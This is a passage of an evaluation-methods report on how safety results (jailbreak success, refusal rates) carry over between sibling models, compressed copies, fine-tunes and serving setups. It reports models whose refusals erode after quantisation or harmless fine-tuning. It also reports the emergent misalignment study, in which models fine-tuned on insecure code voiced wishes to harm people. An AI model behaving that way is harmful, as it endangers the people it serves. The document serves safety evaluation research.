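To estimate reliability, the researchers split a model's 20 answers to each prompt into two sets of ten and correlated the two resulting profiles. A correlation of h between the halves implies a reliability of 2h / (1 + h) for all 20 answers. For example, an h of 0.896 gives a reliability of 0.945, which is typical of these models. In the recipe the researchers studied most closely, correcting for reliability by dividing by 0.945 raises the measured correlation from 0.930 to 0.984 for models that share a pretraining run, and from 0.767 to 0.81 for models from separate runs.

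Averaged over all 25 recipes, the corrected correlation is 0.984 for models that share a pretraining run, 0.811 for models from separate runs of one recipe, and 0.779 for models from different recipes. Squaring these figures shows that a straight-line prediction from one model's profile would capture about 97%, 66% and 61% of the variation in the other's. Most of the loss comes from changing the run, and changing the data as well adds little. Every pair that shared a run agreed more closely than any pair from separate runs of one recipe. Repeating part of the experiment with different safety-training data gave almost the same gap between models that shared a run and models that didn't.

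Much of the 0.811 correlation comes from differences between prompts that affect every model. All the models tend to refuse the bluntest requests, and all are weak against the most effective jailbreak wordings. Each of 1,212 of the prompts combines one of 91 reusable wordings, or templates, with one of 300 harmful requests. For these prompts, the researchers subtracted the estimated average effect of each template and each request. The remaining variation correlated at only about 0.42 between separate runs of one recipe, and the gap in correlation between models that share a run and models that don't grew from 0.210 to 0.525. On plain harmful requests without jailbreak wording, separate runs of the closely studied recipe correlated at 0.89, so one model's results are a better guide to its siblings there.

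Chang and colleagues also looked for the source of the difference inside the models. A model's internal computations include a signal related to refusal, and researchers can express its strength on each prompt as a single value. The team replaced one model's value on each prompt with that of a sibling from another run. Over 12 pairings within one recipe, this moved the edited model's profile about halfway from the usual agreement between runs to the agreement between models that share a run. When the team assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the profile moved further away. Much of the difference between runs may therefore lie in how strongly each model treats a given prompt as something to refuse.

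### Why the same seed does not give the same model

Running a recipe again with the same seed may not reproduce the tested model. Chang and colleagues tried this twice for one model, after checking that the starting weights matched the original's exactly. Models from the three same-seed runs correlated with each other at 0.844 on average. In the same recipe, models from different seeds correlated at 0.814 and models from the same run at 0.985, so reusing the seed closed only about 18% of the gap. On harmless prompts, the same-seed runs were less alike than runs from different seeds, at 0.819 against 0.851.

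The likely cause is rounding differences between the runs. In a separate test, the team compared the weights of three runs with the same starting point. The distance between them was a few millionths of the size of the weights after one training step and about 2% after 100 steps. Each step begins from the result of the last, so small differences can grow. In one full rerun, after 2,500 of the 69,369 steps, the weights were 86% as far from the original run's weights as those of a run with a different seed, and by the end they were 94% as far.

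Sharing only one of the two things the seed fixes, the starting weights or the data order, made no detectable difference. The correlation was 0.822 in either case, compared with 0.823 for models that shared neither. The starting weights do seem to leave other lasting traces. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), random starting weights make a model favour certain tokens, and a statistical test can detect this preference at any later point in training. When Suzuki and colleagues varied only the starting weights, their classifier identified the right model 40% of the time, although some of that success may come from rounding, since even runs with identical seeds diverge. These results are compatible with the jailbreak study, because a trace can be detectable but too weak to change which prompts a model refuses.

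Repeating the safety training changed the models' profiles much less than repeating the pretraining did. When Chang and colleagues reran the safety training from the same pretrained weights with the same seed, the new models' profiles correlated with the old ones at 0.9999. Two models therefore fail on the same prompts because they share the finished pretrained weights, and sharing a seed is not enough. A record that lists a model's seed but not its hash does not identify the model, and an analysis of siblings has to count runs rather than seeds. Most copies in a fleet descend from a single pretraining run, so their agreement is probably closer to 0.984 than to 0.811 if they also had the same post-training.

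### How often a model fails

A correlation measures how closely the patterns of two profiles match and is unaffected by their levels. If one model fails ten percentage points more often than its sibling on every prompt, the correlation between them is still 1. The average rate of non-refusal therefore has to be analyzed separately, and the training data affects it much more than it affects the pattern. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in models' average rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run within a recipe, and 19% to the post-training seed, which sets the order of the safety-training examples. Changing that order leaves the pattern of failures almost the same but raises or lowers the overall rate.

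These shares are rough, with 95% intervals of 12% to 70% for the recipe and 16% to 59% for the run. The ranking also depends on which automatic judge labels the answers. With a different judging model, Qwen3Guard, the run accounts for 49% of the variance and the recipe for 23%. On harmless prompts, where refusing is usually a mistake, the run accounts for 72% and the recipe for 12%.

A single model is poor evidence even about its recipe's average. One model's rate has a standard error of 3.44 points, almost as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation between the recipes' averages. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong in 23.4% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing at random. The same standard error implies that two siblings from separate runs typically differ by 3.44 × √2, or about 4.9 points.

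### What carries over from one run's red-teaming

Red-teamers, who search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, often report which type of attack worked best. That finding carries over poorly to a new pretraining run. Of the 91 attack templates, the one with the highest success rate on one model was also the best on a sibling from the same run in 67% of pairs. For siblings from different runs of the same recipe, the figure was only 27%. A random pick would match about 1% of the time, so the ranking partly reflects the recipe. Each template's success rate comes from only 5 to 24 prompts, which helps explain why the best template differs in a third of pairs even within the same run.

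The table compares how other findings carry over from one model to a second one, depending on what the two share.

| Finding on the first model | Second model shares the pretraining run | Second model is from another run of the recipe | Second model is from another recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt works at least 90% of the time: how often this is also true of the second model | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
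| The most effective tenth of prompts: their success on the second model as a share of their success on the first | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| One template leads another by 10 to 20 points: how often the second model reverses the order | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

In the second row, the 322 prompts that work best on one model keep about 93% of their effect on a sibling from another run, so a set of test prompts built on one model can be reused to expose weaknesses in its sibling. But the set cannot show that the sibling is safe, because it lacks the prompts that work only on the sibling.

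Profiles differ enough between pretraining runs to identify which run a model came from. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference, then matched the other model from each run to the reference with the most similar profile. All 75 matches were correct. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, 98% were correct on average. Identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar run was much harder. Even with the full set of prompts, the matching was right in 24 of 50 cases, compared with about two expected from random guessing among 25 recipes. The team showed this only for models with the same safety-training procedure, so a profile might not identify the run after different fine-tuning.

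### From a billion weights to frontier models

The largest models in the jailbreak study have about a billion weights, so the study doesn't show how much separate runs of a frontier model would differ. The gap in correlation between models that shared a run and models that didn't was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. The lower figure at a billion isn't clear evidence that the gap shrinks with size, because the smaller models failed to refuse much more often, at 78% and 70% by the judge's count against 49% for the billion-weight models. When a model fails on most prompts, its failure rates vary less from prompt to prompt, which by itself lowers the correlation between runs.

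Frontier models also go through more post-training than the models Chang and colleagues trained, which skipped the reinforcement-learning stages of the procedure they followed, although those stages contained no safety data. Heavier safety training might make separate runs more alike by training them all to refuse the same prompts. But it might also remove the failures the runs share and leave mostly those unique to each, which would make one run's results a worse guide to the others.

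The automatic judge labelled many refusals as compliance, which adds further uncertainty. It put the average rate of non-refusal at 52.8%, but a correction based on human labels lowers this to 27.8%. The correction for noise does not remove such errors, since a judge can make the same mistake on all 20 answers. Models that share a run often give nearly identical answers, so the judge may repeat its mistakes on both and make them seem more alike than they are. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models. Before any correction for noise, the correlation was higher between models that shared a run than between models from separate runs, by 0.156 using the human labels and 0.203 using the judge's. The 95% interval for the human figure, 0.036 to 0.294, excludes zero, so the effect is probably real. Its size is less certain because the check covered only 100 prompts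 and one recipe.

Only repeated runs of large models could settle the matter, and they take a lot of computing time. Each of the ten runs by Madaan and colleagues used 256 processors for about 60 hours, or roughly 15,000 processor-hours. Chang and colleagues, using newer processors, needed about 745 processor-hours to pretrain a model with one billion weights and 30 to give it safety training. Repeating the safety training therefore takes about 4% as much processor time as repeating the pretraining, but it shows little of the variation between runs. The large K2-Horizon model has more than 50 times as many weights as the models in the ten-run study, and its pretraining used 72 times as many tokens. A developer that repeated such a run would need the full computing time again for a model it may have no plans to release.

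## Later checkpoints, compressed copies and fine-tuned versions

Models from the same pretraining run can still differ, because the developer trained some for longer or because someone stored the weights with fewer bits or fine-tuned them on new examples. Average benchmark scores usually stay close after such changes, but refusals are less dependable. In several experiments, refusal rates fell by tens of percentage points while ordinary benchmark scores barely changed.

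### Neighbouring checkpoints

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on ten tasks for ten checkpoints from one training run of a model with 1.6 billion weights. The checkpoints are 16 billion tokens apart. The average score rose from 48.7 to 55.7, with one dip of 0.1 points, but scores on single tasks were much less steady. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the score fell by 2.2 points between the eighth and ninth checkpoints, then rose by 4.2 by the tenth. A score on 1,000 such questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so swings of this size are partly noise.

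The team also finished training from the 90% checkpoint three times, each time on a separate sample of the same kind of text. The three final models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. Their scores ranged from 63.1 to 64.8 on CommonsenseQA and from 73.8 to 75.1 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

The average is so steady mainly because it is an average. The standard deviations between the three models on single tasks run from 0.1 to 0.9 points. If the ten tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of their average should be

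√(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₁₀²) / 10 ≈ 0.16 points,

which is close to the 0.1 that Gao and colleagues measured. An evaluator can therefore treat the three models as interchangeable for a claim about the average, but should allow a point or two for a claim about one task. The models also had little room to drift apart. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, had already fallen to about an eighth of its peak when they separated.

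Which of two training methods looks better can depend on the checkpoint tested. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* compares models trained with and without a first phase on artificial sequences, in 12 combinations of model size and training text. It estimates the effect of that phase from the final checkpoint alone and from the average of the last six. For the average over ten tasks, the two estimates always had the same sign and differed by 0.54 points on average. For the grammar test, they had opposite signs in six combinations and differed by 1.50 points on average. In one of those six, the final checkpoint showed a gain of 2.9 points, but the average of the last six showed a loss of 0.3.

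In a longer run, the model with the extra phase trailed the other on a grammar test by 0.7 points after 84 billion tokens and by 15.5 points after 100 billion. The test checks which of two nearly identical sentences the model gives a higher probability, so a small change in probability can reverse many answers at once.

Averaging scores over several checkpoints gives a better estimate of a training method's effect. But a customer runs only one checkpoint, which may score much lower than its neighbours, so claims about a released model should be based on tests of the released weights.

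### Equal scores before the next stage of training

Two checkpoints can match on every test and still respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and continued its pretraining in six branches. Each branch used a different source of text and trained on 500 million tokens, about 1% of the amount already used to train the model. One source was general web text, and another was safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. The researchers then gave all six branches the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals.

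After this fine-tuning, the branches scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The researchers then trained each branch by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same 60,000 pairs of answers, with preferences based on helpfulness, not safety. DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other, while limiting how far the model moves from a frozen copy of itself.

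To separate the effect of DPO from the starting point, the researchers calculated each branch's refusal erosion,

E = R(before DPO) − R(after DPO),

where R is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. Averaged over three sets of requests, the branch that had ended on web text lost 32.2 points and the branch that had ended on safety text lost 24.0. The gap of 8.2 points had a standard deviation of only 0.9 across three seeds. It was widest, at 16.2 points, on XSTest, whose unsafe requests are worded much like harmless ones.

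An evaluator who tested either branch before DPO would have overestimated its later refusal rate by at least 24 points. They would also have had no reason to prefer either branch, since the safety branch did not refuse more at that stage.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Lu and colleagues rewarded the two branches for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and both learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% correct. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch.

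The order of the data mattered as well as its content. The team trained two more branches on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Averaged over the three sets, the branch that ended on safety text lost 20.9 points under DPO, and the one that ended on web text lost 35.9. A list of training data would therefore not distinguish the two branches unless it gave the order.

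The effect may be smaller in models with longer training. When the 500 million tokens made up 1% of earlier training, the safety branch's advantage was 9.1 points on the full set of prompts. It fell to 3.0 points at 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, and to about 0.5 at 0.01%. But the last stages of a large model's pretraining can be much bigger relative to earlier training. For the large K2-Horizon model, they were equal to about 13% of the main stage. Nobody has repeated the experiment at that scale.

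The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier for harmful content detected at most a weak difference between the branches' answers. The last training data changed how readily the model refused, but a claim that it changed harmful output would need separate evidence.

### How rounding changes behaviour

Quantisation changes the weights without any further training. In one common scheme, the software divides the weights into groups of 128, finds the smallest and largest weight in each group, and rounds every weight to the nearest of 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels between them, where b is the number of bits. The levels are

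s = (w_max − w_min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

apart, and no weight moves by more than s/2. If a group ranges from −0.08 to 0.07, four bits give 16 levels spaced 0.01 apart, so a weight can move by up to 0.005. Eight bits give 256 levels, and the largest possible error is 17 times smaller.

These errors pass through the model's layers and alter the scores from which it computes the probability of each next token. The effect on behaviour depends on how close the decision was. Suppose only two tokens are plausible at the start of an answer, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful reply, and the refusal token's score is higher by m. The model then starts a refusal with probability

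1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ).

If rounding lowers m from 4 to 3, this probability falls from 98% to 95%. If it lowers m from 0.5 to −0.5, the probability falls from 62% to 38%, and at temperature 0 the model switches from always refusing to always helping.

Many such switches can cancel out in an average, which can also hide changes in rare behaviour. A fault that affects 1% of prompts can become three times as common while moving the average by only two percentage points. Refusals may be especially vulnerable because many begin with the same few words. A small drop in the probability of those words would push many answers in the same direction, so the changes would not cancel out.

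### Refusals that fell while quality held

Developers often check a compressed model's general quality first and assume its safety has survived too. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption on six models with up to about 7 billion weights, in 51 combinations of model and format, six of which were baselines. A combination counted as a "hidden danger" if its quality stayed within two points of the baseline or improved, but its refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points.

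Nine combinations met this definition, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B. Its BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer's meaning matches a reference answer, rose by 8.5 points, so a developer who looked only at quality would have preferred it to the uncompressed model.

The table shows the results by format. The last column uses an AI judge's labels, which give smaller losses for some versions than the measure that produced the 68-point figure.

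| Format | Approximate bits per weight | Versions tested | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The number of bits alone is a poor guide to whether a test result holds for a compressed copy. Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all store weights in about 4 bits, but refusals changed by less than three points in every Q4_K_M version and by more than 50 in the worst AWQ and GPTQ versions. If a copy is recorded only as "4-bit", that is too little information to apply another copy's result to it. Even with Q4_K_M, one of the six versions failed the study's wider safety checks.

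None of the quality scores Kadadekar tried could replace a safety test. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. All nine hidden dangers still appeared under the second judge's labels, though no humans checked the labels.

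Kadadekar also looked for a cause inside some of the models. Compression barely changed the internal direction that researchers associate with refusal, even in models that had largely stopped refusing. Those models' remaining refusals began in more varied ways, as would happen if rounding had weakened a few standard opening phrases. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true of the compressed models in general, so it did not distinguish the dangerous ones. The cause is still unclear, and testing the compressed model's behaviour was more informative than any of these internal measurements.

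### Smaller and mixed effects of compression

Other experiments found smaller changes, and not always for the worse. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B at 16 bits with three compressed versions, using 300 prompts per test. The plain 4-bit version went along with deceptive requests 53.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for the 16-bit version. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, changed by only 0.4 points, and its score for following explicit instructions fell by one point. But it did 8.3 points worse on ordinary requests from real users, which are often vague.

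With 300 prompts, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about four points if the two sets of answers are independent, so the 11-point rise in deception is probably real. The 4-bit version also fulfilled harmful requests 4.3 points more often, and the 8-bit version went along with deceptive requests 4.3 points more often, but either rise could be due to chance. The AWQ version fulfilled harmful requests 3.7 points less often than the original.

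A smaller model from the same family showed a larger change, but the result is harder to interpret. When Agnihotri and colleagues compressed Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled, according to an AI judge, rose from 57% to 78%. The share of incoherent answers, full of repeated phrases, rose from 3% to 42%. The judge may have counted incoherent answers as compliance, so the model could have become much less useful without becoming that much more harmful. Its multiple-choice scores showed little sign of the incoherence, because choosing between fixed options doesn't require a model to write coherent text.

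In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) applied five compression methods to three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and concluded that compression consistently harms fairness and safety. However, their fairness results varied by model and method. On a test of how evenly a model recognises toxic comments about different groups, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.739 at full precision and stayed within 0.007 of that score when compressed. Gemma 7B scored 0.487 at full precision, and its score fell by 0.074 with AWQ but rose by 0.065 with SmoothQuant.

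Al Hakim and colleagues tested compressed models in English, Korean and Arabic, and found that safety fell most in Korean and Arabic. A developer who compares a compressed model with the original only in English could miss the largest losses. The earlier research they review is also divided. Some studies found that moderate compression made models more resistant to jailbreaks, and one found that larger models behaved more consistently across methods than smaller ones.

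These results support reusing a refusal rate for an 8-bit version if an error of a few percentage points is acceptable and the claim concerns plain requests in a language the evaluator has tested. At 4 bits and below, the result depends so much on the model and the compression method that each version needs its own safety test.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Many people fine-tune models by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W fixed and trains a small correction,

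W′ = W + BA,

where A and B are thin matrices that usually hold less than 1% as many numbers as the model. The seed fixes A's starting values and the order of the examples. If none of the examples involves a harmful request, nothing in the training rewards the model for continuing to refuse one, and refusals can erode as a side effect.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two general question-and-answer datasets, after removing anything related to safety from the data. They repeated each fine-tune with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the data). They gave the models 440 unsafe requests, and in every case the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more of them than the original had.

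The size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B after four epochs on Dolly, the share of unsafe requests fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five seeds. Some of that range comes from randomness in the answers, which the models generated at temperature 0.7. For a rate near 0.78 on 440 requests, this sampling error is at most two points, which alone would spread five scores over 4.6 points on average. The observed nine-point range is about twice that, so the seed probably made a real difference, although smaller than nine points. Fraser and colleagues also singled out this case as the widest of many.

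Most of the damage came from the content of the new examples. When the team replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own answers to the same questions, fine-tuning did far less harm. This suggests that a model fine-tuned on text close to its own output stays closer to the tested version, though the experiment covered only one small model.

### When the measured change depends on the test

A later study from the same laboratory suggests that the effect of fine-tuning is less uniform. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets with four LoRA settings each. They tested the resulting models on 1,840 unsafe requests from several benchmarks. Llama 3.2 1B again became more harmful on average. Two models with 8 billion weights were about as harmful as before, and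 Qwen3-4B, which began with a high rate of harmful answers, improved.

Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs of training and then fell, whereas Fraser and colleagues had found that it stayed high or kept rising. A model may therefore be more or less harmful after five epochs than it was when tested after one.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the choice of benchmark or automatic judge could change the conclusion about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe. One judge checked for harmful content and another for compliance, and their results sometimes differed. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and the first judge labelled many of these replies unsafe. As with the compressed Qwen3-1.7B, the judge counted a loss of ability as a loss of safety. Evaluators comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent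 should therefore read some of the answers before trusting a change in the score.

Accuracy can depend on the seed too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three versions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 Greek questions. The researchers put the sampling error of such a score at ±3.4 points and the variation between runs at roughly twice that. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds (4.4 points) is about two and a half times as large.

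Three runs are too few to estimate that ratio precisely, since without the low score the other two differ by only 0.2 points. In 41% of its answers, the low-scoring version also left out the final answer line the prompt requested, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting may explain part of its lower score.

The language of reasoning, by contrast, did not depend on the seed. The examples directly taught the models to reason in Greek. The original models never did so in 1,000 attempts, while the typical reasoning of all three fine-tuned versions was entirely Greek. Lu and colleagues saw the same contrast in their arithmetic experiment, where both branches learned the rewarded task equally well but differed in how much they still refused. A result about what a fine-tune was meant to teach is therefore more likely to hold for a repeat of that fine-tune than a result about its side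 effects is.

### Broad misalignment after narrow training

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o fine-tuned on code with security flaws sometimes answered unrelated questions by expressing a wish to harm people. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for the effect in 12 open models. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and separately on secure code, with two seeds, and then asked each version to complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times each. One opening was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. In the completion from one model's secure version, the speaker ended the friendship, while the insecure version described threatening the person with a gun. Another AI model scored each completion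 from 0 to 10 for alignment, and the researchers measured how much lower the insecure version scored than the secure one. This comparison excludes any general damage from fine-tuning on code.

| Model | Total weights | Gap with one seed | Gap with the other seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
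| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two models showed a statistically significant gap with both seeds. The last three showed one with only one seed, and the seven models not listed showed none with either. This doesn't show that the last three are misaligned with one seed and fine with the other, because all their gaps point the same way and noise in the measurement can keep a gap from reaching significance. But an evaluator who tested a single fine-tune of each of these three models would have cleared it half the time.

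The gap also tended to grow with size across all the models, and both models with consistent effects have more than 200 billion weights. A clean result from a small member of a family is therefore weak evidence about a large one. Size is not the whole explanation, though, because the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which is as large as the released version but lacks its post-training, showed a smaller gap with both seeds.

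In most cases, the models learned the coding task before the misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout the 40 training steps to find the last one without a significant gap. On average, models had learned 93% of the task by then, which suggests that developers could avoid the problem by stopping early. But the safe stopping point depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a developer who applied the first run's limit to the second would have stopped too late. A gap that isn't significant can also be real if the test was too small to detect it.

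### Which results to reuse and which to repeat

The table summarises the evidence by type of change. Most of it comes from models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

| Change to the tested model | What tended to carry over | What needs a new test |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on similar text | The average over many tasks | Single tasks, especially those that turn on close choices |
| A further stage of post-training | Small differences in general ability between branches | Refusal rates, even if the training has nothing to do with safety |
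| Rounding to between 5 and 8 bits | Refusal rates, to within about three points | Other languages and borderline requests |
| Rounding to 4 bits or fewer | Often general quality and multiple-choice scores | Refusals, deception and coherence, for each model and method |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | No safety result reliably | Refusals and coherence, for each fine-tuned version |
| Repeating a fine-tune with a new seed | The behaviour that the examples directly teach | Accuracy and the rate of harmful answers |
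| Fine-tuning on insecure code | No safety result reliably | Broad misalignment, for each model, seed and stopping point |

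## The same weights on different servers, settings and histories

Copies with identical weights can give different answers for reasons ranging from tiny rounding differences to notes an assistant has saved about its user. How long each difference lasts matters to an evaluator, because one that changes from request to request adds to within-unit variance, while one that stays with a particular copy adds to between-unit variance.

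### Rounding and near-ties

Computers round after each addition, so the same numbers can give different totals when added in a different order. Servers commonly run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the total rounds back to 1, and it does so again when 0.0027 is added.

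A graphics processor splits the long sums inside a model into parts, and the software chooses the split partly by batch size. A prompt's results therefore depend slightly on how many other requests the server is handling. Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), identify this changing load as the main reason hosted models give varying answers at temperature 0. According to *GYROval* (2026), the engineers ran a large open model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. With software that adds in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Such guarantees can reduce a server's throughput by about a third, and hosted services don't currently offer them.

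Rounding changes an answer only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a model with half a billion weights on the same passages alone and in batches of 32. The most likely token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. At all 62, the original top token had been at most about 5% more probable than the next most likely one. Running the passages alone a second time changed nothing, so the differences came from batching.

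Yuan and colleagues show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two answers diverged as a result.

Flips are rare per token but common per answer. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty gave a fine-tuned version of their model school mathematics problems, about 0.65% of tokens flipped between a batch of one and a batch of 32. The answers averaged 119 tokens, so if flips are independent, the chance of at least one is

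1 − (1 − 0.0065)¹¹⁹ ≈ 54%.

Of the answers measured, 53.8% diverged. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens per answer, which gives them many more chances to diverge.

A check for this effect can also miss it by chance. For one model and processor, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no rounding differences with 512-token text, whatever the batch size. At 384 tokens, differences appeared in batches of 8 and 16 but not 32. An evaluator who tried only 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the server always gives the same answer.

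### What rounding does to scores

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 to 8 billion weights at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two processor types, two processor counts and three batch sizes. In bfloat16, one reasoning model's scores on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. With 32-bit arithmetic, its scores did not vary.

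The 9-point figure comes from this AIME, which has only 30 questions. A score based on 30 independent coin tosses has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 points, so changing the hardware had about the same effect as drawing new random answers. This is no evidence that one set-up is better than another. On a test with 500 questions, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

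Rounding therefore behaves mostly like within-unit variance. But repeating a test at temperature 0 on one machine with little other traffic may not reveal this variance, because the same batch size tends to give the same rounding each time. Yuan and colleagues recommend a temperature above 0 with several answers per question, or 32-bit arithmetic if the evaluator uses only one answer per question.

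### Hidden defaults in serving software

Serving programs can make much larger and more lasting differences. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) reports tests of five open models on five popular serving programs and a reference program. The tests used the same weights, processor and prompts throughout, with the temperature set to 0 and a batch size of one. The largest gap was for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a program for running models locally.

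Two of Ollama's defaults account for most of the gap. Ollama added a second start marker to prompts that the researchers had already formatted, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, and turning that off raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the original gap, so they probably overlap.

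These defaults do not affect every model. Qwen3 4B's prompt format has no start marker, and the model's GSM8K scores stayed within 0.4 points across all the programs. An evaluator who checked a serving program with only that model would have found nothing wrong.

Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues corrected the defaults. They traced some to caching, which reuses earlier calculations and so changes the order of the sums, and some to how a program chooses between exactly tied tokens. None consistently raised or lowered scores. The choice of program also changed one model's vulnerability to jailbreaks by 8.9 points, which is large enough to undermine many safety claims. Yet of 2,257 papers that ran open models locally and published no code, only 36% named the program they used.

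### One open model at many providers

Hosted models can have hidden defaults too. In August 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME 32 times at each of 11 providers. It requested high reasoning effort, which makes the model reason for longer. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores. Six providers reached 93.3%, while Groq scored 86.7%, Amazon 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80.0%. CompactifAI scored 36.7%, but it sells compressed models, so it was probably serving a derived version.

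A Microsoft employee attributed Azure's result to an old version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, which ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium. Customers who asked for high effort got a weaker model without any error message. In results published five days after the first list, Azure and Groq both reached 93.3%, but Amazon had fallen to 80.0%. Willison knew of no explanation for Amazon's score.

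The template that wraps each message can lower test results even more. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, publishes a set of requests for checking other providers, covered under "Testing whether a copy matches the tested model". The test counts valid tool calls, which are correctly formatted instructions to use a tool such as a search engine. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid calls. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer who ran the published model on vLLM got only 218.

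Most of the calls were missing because vLLM silently dropped the option that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. For security reasons, it passed on only options that the model's template declared by name. Without the marker, the model carried on writing plain text instead of replying. In other cases, vLLM converted an empty earlier message into a list, and the template pasted the list's programming notation into the prompt. The program that reads tool calls also discarded some because their identifiers were in a slightly different format.

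Fixes to the template raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. More than 300 calls were still invalid, partly because the model called tools that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a separate component that restricts which tokens the model can produce. The service's results therefore come from the weights and that component together, so a provider that copies only the weights should not expect to match them.

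### Chips that miscompute

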